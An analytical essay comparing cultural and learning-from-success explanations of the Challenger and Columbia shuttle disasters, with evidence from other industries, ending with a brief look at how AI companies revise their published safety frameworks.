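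The statisticians already knew which condition to study, but Thiokol's engineers had named temperature as the danger before the launch, and the records of the undamaged flights already existed. Even the simple count of cold and warm flights would have undermined the claim that the record showed no effect. The count could not have established the exact risk at 31 degrees, which lay far outside the data. That uncertainty was a reason to wait, because the temperature would rise again and the shuttle could still have flown later.

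### Limits that did not stop a launch

NASA had several limits that might have served as stopping rules. One, from 1977, required most shuttle systems to be able to survive the failure of one part. After Marshall admitted that the joint might not meet this requirement, headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two shuttle program officials told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. L. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection to the flight.

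Flights also continued after erosion of the nozzle ring exceeded the limit. The 1985 launch constraint was stricter on paper, since Marshall defined it as staying in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to believe it would not recur. But Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint and had the power to waive it, treated it as a duty to discuss the problem before every flight.

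Thiokol's engineers had an informal rule to stay within the conditions of earlier flights. Boisjoly testified that this was why he felt able to support continued flights in normal weather. The recommendation not to launch below 53 degrees was based on the same rule, and following it would have prevented the launch on 28 January.

But experience is a poor guide to when to stop if each successful flight extends the range of conditions considered acceptable. The engineers could treat 53 degrees as acceptable only because a shuttle had survived a launch at that temperature, with worse damage from hot gas than before. In the autumn of 1985, Marshall similarly told headquarters that new ring damage was within previous experience. Starbuck and Milliken's reading fits the joint best here, because success turned once-alarming conditions into the standard for the next flight.

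Nobody had decided in advance how much damage or cold would ground the shuttle until engineers fixed the joint. Mulloy recalled that nobody had ever recommended stopping flights until engineers could eliminate erosion. By the end of 1985, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, believed the company should ship no more motors until it solved the problem. He later testified that he had said so to other members of the team working on the seals, but "not to the right people".

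That team was still looking for a solution in December 1985, when Thiokol asked Marshall to close the ring problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it", since Marshall wanted old problems off the list. On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later said the entry was a mistake.

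## Cultural accounts of Challenger and how they differ

People at NASA and Thiokol repeatedly found burned O-rings after flights and kept recommending the next launch. Starbuck and Milliken attributed this largely to the effect of repeated success on people's confidence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an earlier stage, in which the people working on the boosters came to agree on what counted as a danger.

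Vaughan expected to find wrongdoing because she wanted to study misconduct in an organization not run for profit, and the Presidential Commission seemed to have described a case in which managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. She recalled in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she rejected this hypothesis 13 months into the project, after examining three of the most controversial apparent violations and concluding that all three had complied with NASA's rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and 160 interviews by government investigators. In her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the accident a mistake rather than misconduct.

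### How damage became an accepted risk

Vaughan found that decisions about the joint repeated a five-step cycle. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring, and officially acknowledged that the risk had risen. They reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, that decision became a precedent. Engineers then judged the next damaged ring by what they had already accepted, although the original design had predicted no damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to accept departures from expected performance as normal.

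When engineers judge new damage against the worst they have already accepted, the amount they accept can grow greatly through small steps. For example, if they accept damage up to 20 percent worse than the previous worst, ten increases of the full 20 percent would bring them to about six times the original amount.

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) traced the process to three causes. One, which she called the production of culture, is that a group's solutions to its everyday problems become shared beliefs. Before every launch, the engineers and managers responsible for a part had to declare it an "Acceptable Risk", so they routinely turned technical uncertainty into official certainty. They expected some damage because the shuttle was a new kind of vehicle that NASA meant to repair and reuse. Most flights came back with no booster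 damage, and when damage appeared, engineers usually found a local cause and fixed it.

The warnings were also hard to interpret. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* describes three ways engineers came to discount them. If several clean flights followed a damaged one, engineers could believe they had fixed the problem. If damage followed record cold, they could dismiss it because such cold seemed unlikely to return. And once damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

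Vaughan identifies another cause, which she calls the culture of production: the beliefs about good work that people brought to these decisions from their profession, their agency and the politicians it answered to. NASA had inherited a demand for rigorous, quantitative analysis from the Apollo years. Its bargain with Congress over the shuttle added concern for cost and schedule, and its growing use of contractors added many procedures. Vaughan argues that together these demands made continuing to fly seem proper. The engineers had calculations that supported another flight, a long halt for tests would have disrupted the schedule, and because they had followed every procedure, they were confident that their conclusions were sound.

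Managers and engineers shared these beliefs, since most managers had trained as engineers. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their seals. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster in the sea, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings".

The remaining cause was structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review with four levels. At the lowest level, engineers presented thick packages of charts and might argue for a day. By the top level, the presentation was down to two pages and ten minutes, and most of the doubts were gone. Senior officials therefore knew that the O-rings were eroding but had little reason to question the judgment that this was safe. NASA's internal safety staff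 depended on the agency for money and authority. Outside safety experts were more independent, but they did not inspect often and rarely heard of a problem unless NASA's engineers already thought it was serious.

All three causes were present on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Thiokol's engineers had set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before expensive preparations began at midnight, and they hurried to meet it. They sent out their charts without checking them as a group, and NASA's managers found errors in them. When Thiokol left the line to confer, nobody in Florida or Alabama could tell that its engineers still objected. Vaughan also found that people at those two sites expected NASA to call off the launch, and that the engineers in Utah did not know this.

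Some of Vaughan's best evidence concerns language. Members of the Commission understood "waiving" a launch constraint as ignoring it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded an exception after extra review. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. The Commission reported that a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called the joint's design unacceptable in 1977. Ray had in fact written in his memo that making "no change" to it was unacceptable, and he later joined a team that made some of the changes he had listed.

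Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is harder to accept, because it is at least debatable whether Mulloy met Marshall's own conditions for lifting the launch constraint before each of his six waivers. She also argues that Roger Boisjoly's written warning of a "catastrophe" in 1985 sounded routine inside NASA, because the word was an official category that applied to more than 700 parts. That explanation does not cover his phrase "jump ball", from the same summer, which was not an official category.

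### The amoral calculator

The 1998 article argues against the view that organizations break the law because their managers are what scholars call "amoral calculators", who break it when the profit exceeds the likely penalty. This view appeals to regulators because it suggests a simple remedy, raising the penalty.

Vaughan objects that this kind of rational-choice explanation takes people's preferences as given without asking how they arose. In NASA's case, it would describe managers who put the schedule ahead of the crew's safety, but it would not explain why flying with an eroded O-ring had come to look safe, so that nobody thought they were trading safety for schedule. A heavier penalty for endangering a crew would hardly deter people who believed the crew was safe.

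Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which only two showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The best-known evidence to the contrary is an internal Ford Motor Company memo. It compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a car with a dangerous flaw, with the cost of the expected accidents, valuing each life at $200,000. Vaughan accepts that such calculation happens, but suggests that even at Ford it may have looked like normal business practice.

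None of this refutes Starbuck and Milliken, who described engineers and managers with partly conflicting goals trying to learn from experience, not managers knowingly breaking rules. Both accounts hold that the participants meant no wrong, and Vaughan calls each launch recommendation a rational choice, given how the participants saw their options. She also cites Starbuck and Milliken on hindsight, the tendency to look back from a disaster and notice only the bad decisions. She uses it to explain why the Commission heard from the seven working engineers, out of 15 on the call, who had opposed the launch, but from none who had favored it.

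One part of the criticism still applies. Starbuck and Milliken began with success and asked how it affected people's beliefs, but someone first has to decide that a flight was a success. A shuttle that lands safely with a burned O-ring has completed its mission, but its design has not worked as intended. In Vaughan's account, the group's existing beliefs determine which of these facts its members treat as important.

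Other critics thought Vaughan excused too much. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, Allinson (1998) objects that the word "mistake" hides choices that particular people were responsible for. NASA picked Thiokol's design even though, according to Allinson, it had the lowest engineering rating of the four submitted. Allinson quotes Vaughan's own statement that top officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system, and asks how anyone could call that routine. Allinson also rejects obedience to rules as a defense, because urgent danger can require people to break them, and points out that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings.

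These objections concern blame more than causes. An official can deliberately cut safety staff to save money and still sincerely believe that the remaining staff are enough. Vaughan agrees that people should answer for the harm they do. But Allinson is right that good intentions do not show that the participants took enough care, and neither Vaughan nor Starbuck and Milliken offer much help in judging whether they did.

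### Questions the record can answer

The two accounts overlap so much that their disagreements are rarely clear from general descriptions. It is more useful to ask how the records should differ depending on whether people were learning by experiment or shared beliefs shaped what they saw.

| Question | If people were learning by experiment | If shared beliefs shaped what they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were experimenting? | Some treated flights as tests that might tell them to stop | They thought they were following procedure with a part they understood |
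| Did bad news move beliefs as much as good news? | Damage lowered confidence as readily as clean flights raised it | Engineers explained damage in ways that preserved confidence |
| Which standard did they apply? | They kept the original in view and could say why it had been wrong | They used the last level of damage they had accepted |
| Did steps get smaller as uncertainty grew? | Yes, because warnings called for care | Not necessarily, because the warnings no longer looked like warnings |
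| Would other people with the same incentives have done the same? | Yes, if they had the same evidence | Only if they had also absorbed the same beliefs |

The middle column describes competent experimenters. Starbuck and Milliken expected people to learn badly from ambiguous results, so the record can differ from that column in some respects without refuting their account.

NASA's staff knew that the shuttle was experimental. In a document from March 1981, a month before the first flight, NASA wrote that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything possible, and that they would have to decide whether it was acceptable. Flights were also the only way to learn how the rings behaved in a real launch, though Vaughan notes in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers got no readings from the rings in flight and could examine them only afterwards.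 Yet there is little sign that anyone planned a flight as a test of the joint. Thiokol's engineers knew they were running an experiment when they chilled a ring between metal plates in 1985, but NASA thought it was running a transport service when it launched on a cold morning.

This is why Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. A person who plays it knows that the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's engineers believed, based on their analyses, that the next flight was safe. That fairly describes their state of mind, but Feynman's argument was that surviving one attempt proves little about the next, and this does not depend on whether the player knows the risk.

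The record is less favorable to NASA on the effect of good and bad news. A result can support a belief only if the opposite result would have counted against it, so if clean rings were evidence that the joint was safer, burned rings were evidence that it was more dangerous. Suppose a sound joint destroys the shuttle once in 1,000 flights and shows damage on a tenth of the flights that return safely, while a poor joint destroys it once in 20 flights and shows damage on half of those that return safely. A safe flight with damage then multiplies the odds that the joint is poor by nearly five, and a safe flight without damage roughly halves them.

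With these invented rates, three clean flights outweigh a damaged one, so engineers who relaxed after a few clean flights were not being foolish. But field joints showed damage on seven of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last. Over the whole series, the clean and damaged flights almost exactly cancel, and someone who weighed both would have ended about as worried as at the start. Officials instead grew more confident, because they came to count damage within the predicted range as evidence that their analysis was right. Clean rings and rings with predicted damage then both supported flying, so hardly any safe return could have changed their minds.

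Vaughan reports that NASA always stopped flights to correct problems that clearly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The booster engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch had themselves started an earlier two-month delay. The same culture therefore let people stop a launch, and it failed mainly where the evidence was ambiguous. This fits Starbuck and Milliken's emphasis on unclear results at least as well as it fits a general cultural explanation.

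Engineers who learn that a part tolerates some wear should revise a standard that allows none, and Thiokol had laboratory results to support its limit on erosion. But when erosion of the nozzle ring in April 1985 far exceeded that limit, Thiokol's engineers treated it as a special case and kept the limit for the field joints. On this point, the record is closer to Vaughan's account.

After the damage at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, a careful experimenter would also have approached colder weather a few degrees at a time, if at all. *Challenger* launched with its joints 22 degrees colder, at a temperature nobody had chosen in order to learn from it.

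Whether different people would have made the same decisions is the hardest question to settle from *Challenger* alone. Vaughan stresses that the decisions stayed the same as personnel changed, but the newcomers inherited the incentives as well as the beliefs. The 15 working engineers on the final call had broadly similar training and faced the same pressures, yet they disagreed, so culture may have made the launch more likely but did not determine what each person thought.

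### Columbia as a second test

About 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* lifted off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles (800 kilometers) per hour. Sixteen days later, as the shuttle reentered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and melted its aluminum structure. *Columbia* broke apart, and all seven people aboard died.

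The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared the Challenger and Columbia disasters in chapter 8 of its report. The shuttle's designers had expected neither burned O-rings nor strikes by foam debris. Yet foam may have come off on every mission, and it came off the ramp over the struts that attached the tank to the orbiter on about a tenth of the flights with usable images. NASA classified new cases as "in-family", meaning within its experience. The board compared that experience to an elastic waistband, because it stretched to hold each larger departure from the design.

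In October 2002 a large piece from the ramp damaged a ring on one of the boosters. Managers had classified earlier losses from the ramp as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one the lower status of an "action" item. They set a deadline for dealing with it that fell after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s launch.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for military satellite images of the wing. Managers refused and told them to show a "mandatory need", but didn't explain how to show one. Analysts had to estimate the damage with a model called Crater, and the impact was 400 times outside the limits for which the model had been validated. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, but this time managers had denied them the images, which were probably the only way to prove it.

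The events that led to the second accident are more informative than the accident itself, which is not strong evidence for either account. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as working engineers had thought before *Challenger*, the chance of at least one loss in the next 88 flights was nearly 60 percent. Vaughan warned in her 1996 book that economic pressure was returning to NASA and history was repeating itself. She was right about the pressure, but her prediction had no date, so it was almost certain to come true if the shuttle kept flying.

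Starbuck and Milliken's theory implies that NASA would restore its margins after *Challenger* and cut them again as successes accumulated. NASA did roughly this, enlarging its safety staff after the accident and cutting it again during the 87 missions that followed without a loss. According to Vaughan, these safe returns revived the belief that the shuttle was an operational vehicle, which made the cuts easier to justify.

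The foam fits their theory less well. Before the shuttle ever flew, NASA expected damage to the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat and had budgeted for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles on the first flight, in 1981, people already classed such damage as maintenance and did not need a run of successes to become comfortable with it. This supports the idea that shared categories shape what people notice, but it fits poorly with Vaughan's account of a gradual slide, because foam seems to have caused little alarm at first. She acknowledges the difference and suggests that it may explain why the investigators found no series of memos raising concerns like the one Thiokol's engineers left.

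The accounts also differ on why the reforms after *Challenger* did not last. A theory based on success suggests that people relax as the memory of a disaster fades. Vaughan accepts that this happens but thinks the theory neglects outside pressure. Congress and the White House gave NASA a new goal, the International Space Station, and later cut its budget. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, answered with the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". A new headquarters safety office never received the direct authority the Commission had wanted, and the safety offices at NASA's centers still got their money from the activities they supervised. By early 2003 managers were working to launch a section of the station on a fixed date in February 2004.

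Vaughan has the stronger evidence on this point. Many people at NASA remembered *Challenger* but were convinced that the changes made afterwards had turned NASA into a different agency. According to Columbia Magazine, a woman broke into tears at a NASA lunch after the board's report and told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again."

However, the board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory. She joined the investigation as a consultant and staff researcher and wrote a chapter of the report (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*). She had also spent weeks explaining her theory to journalists during the investigation. The downgraded foam strike and the refused images are facts under any theory. But chapter 8's description of the foam and O-ring histories as following identical paths is partly Vaughan's application of her own theory to a second case.

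### Can the accounts be combined?

A natural compromise is to combine the two accounts. Experimentation explains why margins shrank, since every safe return made the remaining margin look larger than necessary, while culture explains why no one stopped, since the people who saw the warnings had learned to regard them as normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board implicitly leaned toward this view. It cited Vaughan's book for the claim that engineers kept normalizing what they found and, a few sentences later, Starbuck and Milliken for the claim that NASA lived with its problems until it was too late.

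Budget and schedule pressure, which Vaughan includes in the culture of production, may be enough to explain the shrinking safety margins without rational experimentation. This is convincing for the flight rate but less so for the O-rings, because the pressure was there from the beginning, while officials accepted more erosion in stages, citing earlier safe flights.

Vaughan's account adds to Starbuck and Milliken's earlier description of how people become acclimatized to danger, because normalization in her sense also produces official classifications and precedents that successors inherit when those people leave. NASA transferred or retired the managers it held responsible for *Challenger*, and foam remained classified as a maintenance problem for more than 20 years. If individuals getting used to foam had been the only cause, newcomers should have been more alarmed by it.

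Boisjoly had a more personal objection. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had fought the launch and felt that her explanation left him no capacity to act. The division among the engineers that night supports him, and so does NASA's readiness to ground the shuttle for other faults. A culture that compelled people to fly would have compelled them to fly despite those faults too.

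The combined view also risks explaining any outcome. Its defenders can attribute shrinking margins to learning from success and ignored warnings to culture. The view is testable only if evidence could count against each part. Finding that failures did not slow the cuts would count against the claim about direction. The claim about stopping would be weaker if capable outsiders, given the same data before an accident, were no more alarmed than the insiders.

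With those conditions, the compromise fits the O-ring case well. Culture explains nearly all of the foam case, and outside pressure explains much of the flight rate and the cuts in safety staff.

The compromise also means that a stopping rule fixed in advance does little for a group that can reclassify the warning, unless someone outside the group decides whether the limit has been reached. The board therefore recommended an engineering authority with complete control over technical requirements, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA hurried to set up a new safety center before the report came out, then learned that the board had meant something different.

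## Evidence from other industries that success breeds failure

*Challenger* and *Columbia* were two disasters at one agency, so they cannot show that success generally erodes safety margins. The general argument is that success leads organizations to cut their margins, and that smaller margins lead to failure. Researchers have looked for this pattern in rockets, medicine, power stations, bridges and airlines, but few measured both effects.

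### Launch records and a statistical trap

In 2010 Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai asked whether organizations that launch rockets learn more from success or from failure. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they reviewed more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations with past launch failures were less likely to have later ones than organizations without. After a year, organizations retained an estimated 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70 percent and 4 percent would remain after three years.

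Madsen and Desai studied success and later failure, but they did not measure the safety margins that are supposed to connect the two. They also found less than the phrase "success breeds failure" suggests. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes them as finding little "significant organizational learning from success", though they allowed that it might occur in other settings. Learning little from a run of successful launches need not make the next launch more dangerous. Rocket makers also have unusually many failures to learn from.

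A more serious objection is that the statistical method can find an effect where none exists. Madsen and Desai, like several other researchers, related an organization's chance of failure to its running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tried this method on random data, in which each of 1,000 attempts had the same 1 percent chance of failing and no learning took place. Across 1,000 such trials, the method usually found a statistically significant effect, in which past failures seemed to make failure less likely and past successes seemed to make it more likely.

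Suppose, for example, that an organization's 5th and 12th launches fail. If a researcher groups the launches by the number of earlier failures, launches 1 to 5 form one group and launches 6 to 12 form the next. Because each failure closes a group, each group is a run of successes followed by a failure. The failure therefore always comes when the group's count of successes is highest, so success appears to make failure more likely even if every launch has the same chance of failing, regardless of earlier results.

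The same method, applied to 41,704 liver transplants, also appeared to show learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in comparable random data. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then used a simpler test on more than 111,000 American transplants, checking whether patients did better when the previous patient at the same hospital had died within a day. Their risk of dying that quickly was higher, at about 1.8 percent instead of 1.1 percent. The hospital may have had tired staff or sicker patients at the time. Deaths further back, up to ten transplants earlier, made no clear difference.

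The other factors in Madsen and Desai's model may have reduced this problem, so the criticism does not refute them. It does make their result weak evidence for a general law, and other studies conflict with it. Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino found that heart surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. *Driven to Distraction* calls the evidence on learning from failure inconclusive and even conflicting. It proposes that failures caused by human error absorb so much attention that organizations neglect other causes, and failures from those causes rise as failures from human error fall.

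### From success to smaller margins

A near miss is an event that ended well but could easily have ended in disaster. Counting near misses as successes makes people's record look better than it should. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people count them this way and whether they take more risk as a result.

In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who succeeded and the one who narrowly escaped failure similarly, but their ratings of the manager who failed were clearly different. PsyPost describes a similar result for flying, in which people judged hypothetical pilots who had close calls much like pilots who had no incident.

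In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses were more likely to choose a risky option than people who did not. This can be sensible, since a near miss is weak evidence that the danger is small. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suspect that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. If they are right, the riskier choices are more like Starbuck and Milliken's acclimatization than like learning from an experiment.

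These experiments support the first link, but only for individuals who read about a situation and made a choice. No participant had to defend a decision to colleagues or pass a safety review. The effect also depends on how people interpret the near miss. PreventionWeb distinguishes near misses that make a system look resilient from those that make it look vulnerable. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, people may conclude either that the city is safe or that it was lucky.

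In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed a theory from the two shuttle accidents and tested it on drug companies. Their data covered every firm that introduced a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2004, a total of 146 firms according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* After a serious error, a firm ran larger clinical trials and published more of the results. This effect weakened with time, and further errors followed.

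This study is more useful than most because it addresses both links, but other explanations are possible. A firm that runs very large trials after a scandal and smaller ones later may have overreacted at first and then returned to a sensible trial size. Some drug harms also take years to appear, so an error discovered after attention has faded may come from trials the firm ran before it faded.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of success from the effect of time passing. In UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to do Better Remembering Lessons*, Polidoro lists several things that happen in the years after a disaster: regulators and journalists turn to other problems, employees leave, new executives arrive, and the lack of failures creates a false sense of security. Only the last is an effect of success. Polidoro's example is BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery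 killed 15 people in 2005, and five years later an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11.

A margin can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (Freudenburg, 1992) included the "atrophy of vigilance" among the dangers that formal risk assessments tend to overlook. Freudenburg noted that people find it hard to stay attentive when watching equipment that runs itself except in an emergency. An inspection may then stay on the schedule for decades while inspectors notice less and less.

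Shortage of money is a rival explanation for all of this, and there is direct evidence for it. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) cites research by the economist Nancy Rose which found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other incidents. It also reviews a study of 74 American nuclear plants from 1980 to 1985. When a utility earned a low return on its assets, its plants later had more "significant events", the regulator's term for incidents such as complicated shutdowns, damage to important safety equipment and unplanned releases of radioactivity. Marcus and Nichols warn that this study included many variables for so few plants. But in both industries, financial success seems to have protected safety, so if success breeds failure, the success involved must be a clean safety record.

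### From smaller margins to failure

Marcus and Nichols also studied two nuclear plants in depth over several years. The plant with the stronger reputation for safety lost a significant part of its resources and moved closer to the boundary of safe operation. Its managers then changed how they ran it. Marcus and Nichols found that organizations in this position generally replace staff, hire consultants, copy other organizations and give more control to headquarters. They often make these changes only after a painful public incident and under outside pressure.

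The second link therefore held only partly. A smaller margin led to warnings, and the warnings led to a recovery. Marcus and Nichols describe four possible results of a drift toward the boundary: an organization may have a serious accident, or it may recover and end up closer to the boundary than it started, about as far away, or further away. Because the researchers studied only two plants, which they chose for their contrasting reputations, their study cannot show how common each result is.

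Figures for the wider nuclear industry suggest that outside pressure helps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept a "watch list" of the plants it thought had the worst safety problems. From 1985 to 1989 those plants raised their average spending on operations and maintenance by 77 percent, compared with 36 percent at the others. More spending does not guarantee more safety, and some of the money may have gone on paperwork. Still, under Starbuck and Milliken's account, safety margins at those plants would have kept shrinking until a serious failure, and the regulator seems to have interrupted that process.

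Bridges seem to fit the theory better. Sibly and Walker (1977), in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, observed that major bridge failures had come about 30 years apart. The Dee Bridge in England failed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, and several steel box-girder bridges failed around 1970. In their account, engineers kept extending a successful type of bridge until a factor that had hardly mattered in earlier versions caused a failure. At Tacoma Narrows that factor was wind. The deck was so light and slender that a wind of about 40 miles (64 kilometers) per hour twisted it apart.

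This history supports both links, because engineers drew confidence from earlier bridges, made later ones slimmer or longer, and eventually went too far. A common explanation for the interval is that engineers who remember the last collapse take about 30 years to retire. The regularity is less impressive than it looks, because the list of five dates leaves out many other collapses, such as those of the Ashtabula River bridge in Ohio in 1876 and the Silver Bridge, between Ohio and West Virginia, in 1967. With enough failures to choose from, someone can find one near any 30-year mark.

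The list also leaves out bold designs that worked. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York nearly doubled the record for the longest span, and it is still standing.

### Commercial aviation as a counterexample

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) describes US airlines as having reached unprecedented levels of safety. They should have become more dangerous if a long run of success usually led to more failures. The paper gives the risk as 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. That would be one death in about 33 billion passengers, or several decades of American air traffic. The intended unit was probably passenger-miles, which would still make the risk tiny.

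Madsen and colleagues examined what US airlines learned from near misses between 1990 and 2007. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines improved after a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before. They learned little from near misses that seemed harmless or fitted no category. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) adds that airlines also improved after accidents, including those of their competitors. Madsen thought airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry.

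Several features of the industry could explain this record. Airlines make millions of flights, so they see many small failures before a large one. Reporting rules turn many of those failures into records that other airlines can use. Regulators and accident investigators work outside the airlines and do not depend on them for money, unlike NASA's safety staff, who work within NASA and depend on it for funding. Airlines also fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft for decades, so past flights are good evidence about future ones.

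These conditions arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Research on near misses most strongly supports reporting combined with a history of accidents, since airlines had to recognize a danger before they learned from it. Spending at nuclear plants is some evidence that outside regulators helped. The case for stable designs rests mostly on statistical reasoning about what people can infer from a safety record.

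Even a large number of reports may be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four American airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had the most such events, 21, but it was also the busiest. Memphis had only five, but that was about 30 for every 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with about 8 in Atlanta and 5 at John F. Kennedy in New York. Madsen and colleagues ask whether a high number means that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are better at handling aircraft close together. The counts alone don't show which, and five events in a month may be partly due to chance.

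Aviation also has cases of safety margins shrinking after success. Alaska Airlines stretched its greasing schedule. In March 2000, Southwest Airlines flight 1455 approached Burbank, California, steeply and too fast, ran off the end of a short runway, broke through a metal fence 14 feet (4 meters) high and stopped near a gas station. Similar "slam dunk" landings had worked before, and Madsen and colleagues call the case a clear example of normalization of deviance. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. The pilots had used up their margin on speed and angle at a runway that left little margin for stopping, which supports the second link.

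Accidents can also become rarer while some safety margins shrink, if better warning systems reduce the risk of flying faster than airlines' cuts to other protection increase it. Aviation's falling accident rate is therefore strong evidence against the claim that success must end in more failures, but only weak evidence against the claim that success leads people to cut margins.

A more recent accident shows a weakness in how airlines learn. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board counted 85 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Records of these encounters existed before the collision, but nobody acted on them in time.

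### The margin cuts nobody investigates

Accident investigations miss the organizations that cut their safety margins without causing harm, and research on near misses can have the same gap. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis studied, and that people had ignored or misread most of them. This does not show how often a near miss leads to a disaster. Marcus and Nichols cite an old estimate, from a manufacturing plant, that for every incident with serious consequences there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none.

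An invented example shows how far this gap can mislead an investigator. Suppose 1,000 organizations have long safe records and 800 of them cut their margins. If the cuts are harmless and 2 percent of each group has a disaster, there will be 16 disasters among the organizations that cut and 4 among those that did not. An investigator who studies all 20 disasters will find that 80 percent followed a cut, even though cutting made no difference.

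If the cuts doubled the risk to 4 percent, there would be 32 disasters after a cut and 4 without one, so the share of disasters that followed a cut would rise only to 89 percent. With a few dozen accidents, an investigator could hardly tell the two cases apart. Comparing the organizations that cut with those that did not would show the difference directly, but it would require records from the 960 or more organizations that had no disaster.

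Studying only cases that ended in accidents overstates how often cutting a safety margin ends badly. A sample of organizations with long safe histories can understate the risk, because those histories may include dangerous cuts that happened to do no harm. Marcus and Nichols point out that scholars who thought accidents inevitable studied accidents, while those who believed in highly reliable organizations studied aircraft carriers and other places with long safe histories.

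The nuclear data are partly free of this problem because the regulator recorded significant events at every plant, including those that never had a serious accident. No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, so a study of meltdowns alone would have had nothing to compare. In one analysis that Marcus and Nichols review, the 10 worst plants averaged 2.7 significant events a year, the middle 67 averaged 1.23 and the best 14 averaged 0.23.

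## Which safety margins AI companies have cut, and why

Cuts to safety margins are easier to study at AI companies than in most industries because several AI companies publish their safety frameworks and any revisions to them. A safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Outsiders can compare the old rules with the new ones without waiting for a disaster, and the company often explains the change.

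The explanations matter because a company may cut a margin for different reasons: its earlier releases went well, it understands the risk better, a rival is moving faster, or caution costs too much. Starbuck and Milliken's account of organizations that learn by experiment covers the first two. A company that shortens its tests because a rival is about to release a better model has learned nothing about its own model's limits.

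### Iterative deployment and GPT-2

OpenAI releases increasingly capable systems in steps and uses the experience from each to prepare the next, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains that the company had once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. By then it expected a series of gradually more useful systems. It thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, and so held that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

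OpenAI's experience supports part of this argument. The company began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Without that experience, staff might have kept preparing for the wrong dangers. But the company warned in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

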